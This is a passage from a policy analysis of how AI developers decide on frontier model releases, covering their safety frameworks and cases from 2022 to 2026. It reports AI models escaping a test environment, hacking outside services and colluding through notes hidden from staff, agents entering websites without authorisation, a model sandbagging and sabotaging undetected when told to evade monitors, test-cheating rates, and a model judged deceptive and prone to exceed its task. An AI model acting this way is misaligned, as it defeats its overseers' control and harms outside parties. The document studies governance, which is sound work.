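This is a sensible place to start, but it measures an ability, which is only a surrogate endpoint for harm. Defenders need the same skill, so officials would still have to judge how much of it to allow and with what safeguards. The risk from biological weapons is even harder to test, since nobody can run the full experiment. *Certified Safe* predicts that an approval regime would produce better tests, because companies that want permission will pay to develop them. That is plausible, but officials would have to review the first models before those tests existed.

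### Updates and copies

Frontier models also change faster than most regulated products. Castro contrasts development cycles of months with safety reviews of new aircraft that take five to nine years. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares models that come and go in 10–15 months with drugs that take 10–15 years to develop. The drug comparison is unfair because those years start at the drug's discovery, and the FDA's final review usually takes only about a year. Still, a one-year review could use up most of a model's commercial life.

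Under *Certified Safe*'s scheme, the regulator starts much of its work early, planning tests during the months of training and checking results as they arrive. When a developer later retrains a model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the regulator and repeats some of the tests while customers keep using the model. The history of medical devices shows how a lighter review of updates can go wrong. The maker of a device with premarket approval can file *supplements*, which are requests to modify it. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50, and they note that the result can be essentially a different device. The FDA still records any recall under the original approval. It did so with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart, although the fault came from a change made through a supplement.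 An AI regulator would need to track how much a model had changed since its last full review, as well as the size of each update.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product without the cost of training it, whereas someone who steals a drug's formula still needs a factory. The weights can also be stolen before launch, when a regulator that reviews only releases is not yet involved. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes requiring security measures before training begins, though it says that even large investments in security may not stop a determined foreign state.

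The developer can make unauthorised copies as well. A drug company would gain little by secretly giving an unapproved pill to its own staff, but an AI company could gain a lot by letting its engineers use an unapproved model. It could also show the regulator one model and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* suggests technical checks to confirm that the regulator has the right model, and protection for employees who report violations. The Volkswagen case supports protecting these employees, though regulators had to wait years for someone to speak up.

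Castro's objection about copying is that people can download open-weight models from abroad, so American rules would burden American companies without keeping dangerous abilities out of reach. In the calculation, H should include only the harm that a release adds. If an equally capable foreign model will be available in six months, blocking an American one prevents at most about six months of harm, plus whatever software makers can avert by using the time to patch their products. The objection is therefore strong for models that foreign developers have already matched, but weak for the most capable model in the world, because nobody can yet get the same abilities elsewhere.

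Because model weights are easy to copy, a regulator also has reason to treat their release more strictly than access to a hosted model. The regulator can allow a limited launch of a hosted model while it still has doubts, but it has to resolve those doubts before the weights become public.

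## Who makes the decision inside AI developers today?

No American law requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before its release, so a developer's own rules largely determine who can release one. Most large developers publish these rules in a safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account. OpenAI and Anthropic give some of the fullest accounts of who decides on a release.

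### OpenAI's path from testing to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. A launch goes through these steps:

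1. Staff test the model and send the results to the *Safety Advisory Group*, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached one, staff write a second report on how someone could cause severe harm with it, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work.
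4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has the authority to decide whether the framework applies in unclear cases and to approve the company's accounts of how severe harm could come about, but it can't hold up a launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, since the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

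A chief executive who overrules a warning from the group should expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details.

As with launches, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. The same person can therefore approve a launch and relax the rule that would have prevented it, unless the board intervenes. The framework also lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

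### Is the 2025 framework still in force?

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the April 2025 version of its framework, although it has promised to. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra as Critical.

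The revision is overdue in one respect, since OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The 2025 version has no worked-out standard for safeguards at that level and requires the company to halt further development until it has one. It doesn't name anyone to judge whether a new standard is good enough, so under the general rule the chief executive decides that too.

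### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also serve a stated public purpose. The non-profit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI has its legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

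- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. It can require additional safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
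- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee can therefore veto a release, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it only review decisions, which the full board alone can reverse. OpenAI has not added the veto to either of its published frameworks, so an employee who relied on them would underestimate the committee's power.

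A launch goes ahead unless the committee uses its veto. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but no minimum notice of a launch, so the committee may learn of one too late to examine it. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorneys general would have to enforce the conditions if OpenAI broke them, but they have no vote on individual models.

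### Responsibility in the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and with EU rules. The framework divides legal responsibility between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, is responsible for compliance there, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

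A regulator can learn from this which company to pursue, but not which person approved a launch. On that question, OpenAI refers readers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework. The Irish directors could perhaps refuse to offer a model in the EU, since their company is the provider, but the framework gives them only "oversight" and no explicit veto.

OpenAI is more specific about how it changes this second document. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several department heads can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The head of preparedness is among those who can propose them. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the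 preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic bases its decisions less on individual launches. The main document under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) is a *Risk Report*, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and explains whether the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

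Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. They must promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so these two bodies normally learn of the decision after it has been made.

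Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group. The officer approves relevant deployment decisions, checks that major contracts comply with the policy, receives reports of violations and makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means. If an employee reports the officer, the report must go to at least one board member. The policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of the rest of the business. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer.

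### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is a small body meant to hold Anthropic to its public purpose. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, became a trustee in July 2026.

The trust's greatest power is to elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Trustees who thought the chief executive was taking reckless risks could choose directors willing to dismiss the chief executive, but that would be a slow way to stop a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

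Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026), and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms. But they receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

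Anthropic needs both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report only when *marginal risk* plays a major role in its case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models.

Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. If Anthropic argues that its safeguards will stop nearly all of them, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the release. If it instead argues that its safeguards are weak but the release would make little difference because a rival's equally capable model is already available, the board and the trust must approve too. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that its rivals would do the harm anyway. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument, but the chief executive decides, as in the ordinary process.

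The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role", and most real cases will probably mix the two arguments. The decision presumably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and whose own decision the veto would restrict.

### Who can rewrite Anthropic's policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board therefore has more control over the policy than over most launches, while the trust can only advise.

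Anthropic often changes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the February rewrite was substantial. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Because a policy change like this affects every later launch, the power to approve it may matter more than a veto over a single model.

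Three practices make it harder for Anthropic to depart from the policy unnoticed. It shares an unredacted copy of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and about once a year it pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. It must also disclose in each Risk Report any notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that give less detail about individual decisions, and the companies may have changed them since.

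Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring formal internal approval. When a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, staff must write a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model cannot be generally released until an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company gives its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of such bodies. Senior Google DeepMind executives lead both councils, so management is still reviewing its own product.

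At Microsoft, staff send their assessment of a high-risk model and a recommendation for deployment to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. The company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them.

Under Meta's framework, senior leaders decide whether to deploy a model after hearing from internal and outside experts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so other directors could hardly stop a launch he wanted. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks, but did not explain whether that person could stop a release.

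The table lists only powers that the companies or the attorneys general have set out. A board can usually also overrule or dismiss a chief executive under ordinary company law.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who must be told | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board, and the Safety and Security Committee under the attorneys general's conditions | Safety and Security Committee, with no fixed timing | Chief executive, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse |
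| Anthropic | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and trust, normally after the decision | Board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | The same body, by withholding approval | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified |
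| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified, but the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
| Meta | Internal teams, with outside experts | Senior leaders | Nobody named | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified |
| xAI | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified | Nobody named | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified |

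### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's 2025 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on internal responsibility, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

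- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risks from day to day.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the core business.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the system works and reports to the overseers.

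Banks divide risk management in much the same way. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities.

The Code separates the people who profit from a launch from those who monitor its risks, much as Fama and Jensen would advise. But it doesn't give the risk executive a veto. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it can choose who makes that judgment. Its chief executive could decide alone, against the risk executive's advice, and the company would still have assigned all four responsibilities.

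Outsiders also have difficulty checking who holds these posts. OpenAI identifies the directors of its Irish subsidiary as the overseers but does not publicly name the executives or auditors with the other three responsibilities. The fuller version that EU officials can see may name them.

### What the rules leave open

Most of these rules describe what happens when everyone agrees. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions the group needs, so the chair could recommend a launch that four members oppose. The framework sets no voting rule or minimum attendance. At Anthropic, two people decide, and the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. It could be read as giving each a veto, since the report needs both approvals, or as letting the chief executive prevail as the officer's superior. Anthropic hasn't published who appoints the officer or who can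 dismiss them, information that would help settle the question.

Neither company specifically promises to record dissent. OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning but not necessarily the views of members who disagreed. Anthropic does somewhat better, because the board and the trust receive the internal feedback along with the Risk Report, and that feedback should include any strong objection. By comparison, the FDA's file on eteplirsen preserves Ellis Unger's objections, so outsiders can judge whether Janet Woodcock was right to overrule him.

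Company announcements are also vague about which individuals made a decision. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that the evidence had "led us to conclude last night" that the company could not rule out Critical abilities. It mentioned neither the chief executive nor the advisory group, although only the group is formally responsible for assessing whether a model has reached a threshold.

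It is also unclear who may waive a requirement. OpenAI's framework forbids deploying a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but also allows the chief executive to accept any remaining risk. A chief executive who wanted an exception could avoid declaring one by judging the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could do something similar by interpreting the policy generously.

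Deadlines are mostly missing too, though OpenAI has set one for responding to security alarms during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring that alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity by default, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. For a launch, OpenAI has set no deadline for the Safety Advisory Group, and if the group has not finished by the launch date, the chief executive can go ahead without it.

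## What happened when internal authority was tested?

Most of what outsiders know about disputed releases concerns OpenAI, because its former directors and executives testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk argued that OpenAI had improperly turned from a charity into a business. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter, since a witness who lies risks prosecution. But several of these witnesses had fallen out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and OpenAI called the case mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

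### ChatGPT, 2022

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had not yet published a safety framework. A non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive, but management decided on the launch alone, and apparently no rule required it to ask the board first.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when ChatGPT was released, said in a 2024 interview that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the same under oath at a trial in 2026, adding that she was not surprised because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). Toner concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

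Directors who first see a product in screenshots have no chance to decide for themselves whether its launch is minor. OpenAI's management may have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to mention to them, since ChatGPT was a chat window for a model from a family that developers could already use, and the company called it a research preview.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

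Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of him, an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. The public learned of it in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed that some search results had come from an early version of GPT-4. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman a year later.

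The test was small, and the main concern is how easily Microsoft avoided the review. Microsoft already had a copy of the model, so the joint board could withhold approval but had no practical way to stop the test.

### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. The Deployment Safety Board would normally have reviewed the new model, unless OpenAI's lawyers decided that no review was needed.

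Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the lawyers had decided exactly that. She checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave a similar account in her deposition and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a news report reposted by Sarkariforms.

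Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman released the model without any safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert witness on how non-profits are run. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were true. Murati's testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman misreported the legal advice, but it does not establish that the model skipped review.

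Even if only the narrower claim is true, the process had a weakness. A safety board cannot review a model that nobody sends to it, and the person who wanted the launch was also telling colleagues whether a review was necessary. Murati found the discrepancy only because she asked Kwon herself. European banks reduce this problem by letting the risk department insist on a full review.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

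On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to do this, and four of its six members made the decision. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

The four directors who dismissed Altman told almost nobody beforehand, and Microsoft heard only shortly before the announcement. Murati, who briefly became chief executive, later testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). But within days of the dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale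 of employee shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Rosie Campbell, then an employee, testified that she had thought his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. These events happened largely in public, so the facts are much better established than in the earlier cases. The directors' reasons are more disputed. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is compatible with the former directors' account. Their main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board in that position cannot oversee safety either, whatever it thinks of a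 particular model.

The board had formal authority over the chief executive but could not keep the company running without him. Dismissing him was also an extreme way to enforce oversight. Employees might have tolerated a three-week delay to one product, but the dismissal required them to accept a new leader and perhaps lose a great deal of money.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more than its policy required. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had authority over the final decision.

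Anthropic told the public what the model could do and which kinds of organisations would get it. Outsiders know much less about its internal discussion, such as whether the two deciders disagreed at first or whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust influenced them. Anyone could confirm that the model was not on general sale, but almost all the evidence for Anthropic's reasons comes from the company itself.

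The company gave up two months of wider sales before it released Claude Fable 5. But it gained customers among the selected organisations and a reputation for caution, so the restriction probably cost less than it first appears.

### Astra, August to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four services OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Astra, a newer model, was not involved, but the attack changed how OpenAI developed it.

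| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
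| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying users and developers to follow within days |

Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have judged whether the model met the threshold, and the chief executive should have decided whether to release it, but OpenAI did not say in its announcements who made either decision. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other senior researchers briefed reporters, but they may only have been explaining what others had decided.

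The US government knew about the delay early. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The public had less information. When OpenAI announced its new security measures on 18 August, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could hardly judge whether the measures were adequate. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported a separate incident that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public, in which a swarm of the company's agents seized control of a page on a German wiki.

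OpenAI based the Critical rating on its own tests and on assessments led by experts. On 1 September it reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control in a well-protected operating system. In OpenAI's test of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, Astra exploited them far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had the wider access that OpenAI planned to give defenders for that comparison, not the settings for ordinary users.

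On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities, but its September announcement did not mention any findings from them. An outside check on the safeguards would have been even more valuable. OpenAI could release the model only if it found the safeguards sufficient, so it had more to gain from a mistake about them than from one about the rating.

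Nearly all the evidence on Astra's safeguards also comes from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though separate filters might have caught some of those. In another test, the models were given very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

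OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. Still, a model that hides well could also behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, so the zero in the cheating test is less reassuring. OpenAI called the problem serious but still released the model.

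OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the pause, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. By pausing, OpenAI also risked falling behind Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

But the restraint was partial and short. Although OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until a standard for safeguards exists, the company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale training. It then strengthened the safeguards, tested them and declared them sufficient in less than four weeks. That conclusion may well have been right, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, which the FDA would not let a drug company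 do for its own drug.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but delayed it. The formal roles were the same as for Astra, and the company again did not say who made the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the delay publicly. The Associated Press attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), which suggests that staff objections reached someone willing to act on them.

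OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it earlier that day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but most reports describe a cancellation. OpenAI said that other models would follow.

Jain told CTV News that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but worse than it should have been at staying within its authorised task and at telling users what it had done (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

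Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that internal testing can stop a release. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover dangerous abilities but not dishonesty, so the company seems to have applied a stricter standard than they required. However, it did not publish a pass mark, so if a later model passes, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model improved or the company lowered its standard.

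Circumstances also made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade rather than its main product. A week earlier, it had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been embarrassing then, and it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done in a quieter month with a rival ahead.

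### How far voluntary restraint goes

The cases from 2026 suggest that AI companies sometimes hold back a model without a government forcing them to. Anthropic limited a model that its policy would have let it release, and OpenAI dropped one a few weeks before launch. In each case, though, management appears to have restrained itself. None of the cases shows a safety committee, board or trust stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted, and the directors who confronted a chief executive in 2023 lost.

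Nobody can tell from these cases how often companies refuse to launch. Some refusals stay private, so a company might be more careful than it looks. Suppose a developer considers twenty releases and rejects four. It announces one rejection, a newspaper uncovers another, and the other two never become public. Outsiders would see sixteen launches and two refusals, and estimate a refusal rate of 11% when it is 20%.

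The record also leaves out launches that went ahead over an objection, which could make a company look more careful than it is. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo was heard in court more than two years after the event, and only because she had left the company and Musk had sued. If someone at OpenAI or Anthropic objected to a release in 2026 and was overruled, the public may not hear of it until 2028, if ever. Companies could fix much of this by publishing how many decisions were changed, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

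Whether a company shows restraint also depends on what its competitors do. In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for the industry to slow down, so that no company would have to do so alone. By the end of that month, a lawsuit had accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. If the lawsuit succeeds, companies will find it harder to coordinate a slowdown, and each will have to weigh pausing against the risk that its rivals keep going.

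## Should someone inside the company be able to veto the chief executive?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive decides on launches, alone or with one colleague. A company could let someone else stop a launch. Whom it chooses affects how much that person knows, how quickly they can act and whether they dare to object.

### Five ways to divide the decision

OpenAI's chief executive hears from an advisory group and then decides whether to deploy a model. This is fast, makes clear who is responsible, and lets the chief executive consult anyone in the company. But the advisers work for the person they advise, so a frank objection could harm their careers, and the chief executive can ignore it.

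A company could let a safety officer stop a release, much as the Qualified Person can hold back a batch of drugs. An officer who works on safety full time knows the tests and the people who ran them, and can decide within hours. But if the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the veto may last only until its first serious use. Swiss banking rules reduce this problem by having the board appoint and dismiss a bank's chief risk officer.

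Another option is to require both the chief executive and the safety officer to sign, which is one reading of Anthropic's policy. The main difference from a veto is that if the officer says nothing, the launch waits instead of going ahead. This helps an officer who is overworked or nervous, because withholding a signature is easier than confronting the boss. But each signatory can claim to have relied on the other.

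A board committee has less to fear from the chief executive, who cannot dismiss the board but can be dismissed by it. Its problem is getting reliable information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto of this kind but is not guaranteed notice of a launch.

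The veto could also belong to an outside trust or ethics board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, explain that a company can bind itself by contract to follow an outside board's decisions, whereas management can disband an internal one. The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust several years in advance, so the company can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money.

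A contract can't physically stop a launch, though. A company could release the model and pay damages, which would be little use once the weights were public. Outside boards also tend to meet rarely. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board with two official meetings a year. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which was the strongest protest they had but left Axon with fewer critics.

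| Arrangement | Information | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive decides on advice | Good, if advisers speak freely | Low | Hours | One person answers for the launch | Little for the advisers |
| Safety officer can stop it | Good | Moderate | Hours or days | Clear, if the officer gives written reasons | Weak, unless the board controls the job |
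| Two people must agree | Good | Moderate | Hours or days, with a risk of deadlock | Shared, so each can blame the other | Weak, unless the board controls the second person's job |
| Board committee can stop it | Mostly second-hand | Higher, though directors may also want growth | Days or weeks | Shared among the members | Strong against the chief executive, weaker against the owners |
| Outside trust or board can stop it | Poorest | Highest, if its funding is secure | Often weeks | Unclear, unless someone oversees it | Strong, if the contract limits removal |

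A company can easily improve some of these ratings. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member of an ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be a decision the member made. A company could write the same protection into a safety officer's contract. Giving outsiders an insider's knowledge is harder, because it takes time and access to material the company wants to keep secret.

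### Risk officers in the 2008 banking crisis

Several researchers have studied banks that entered the 2008 financial crisis with a *chief risk officer*, an executive who manages risks across the whole bank. Nobody has comparable data on safety officers at AI developers.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38% over those 18 months. For 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones, the paper also records whether the risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive.

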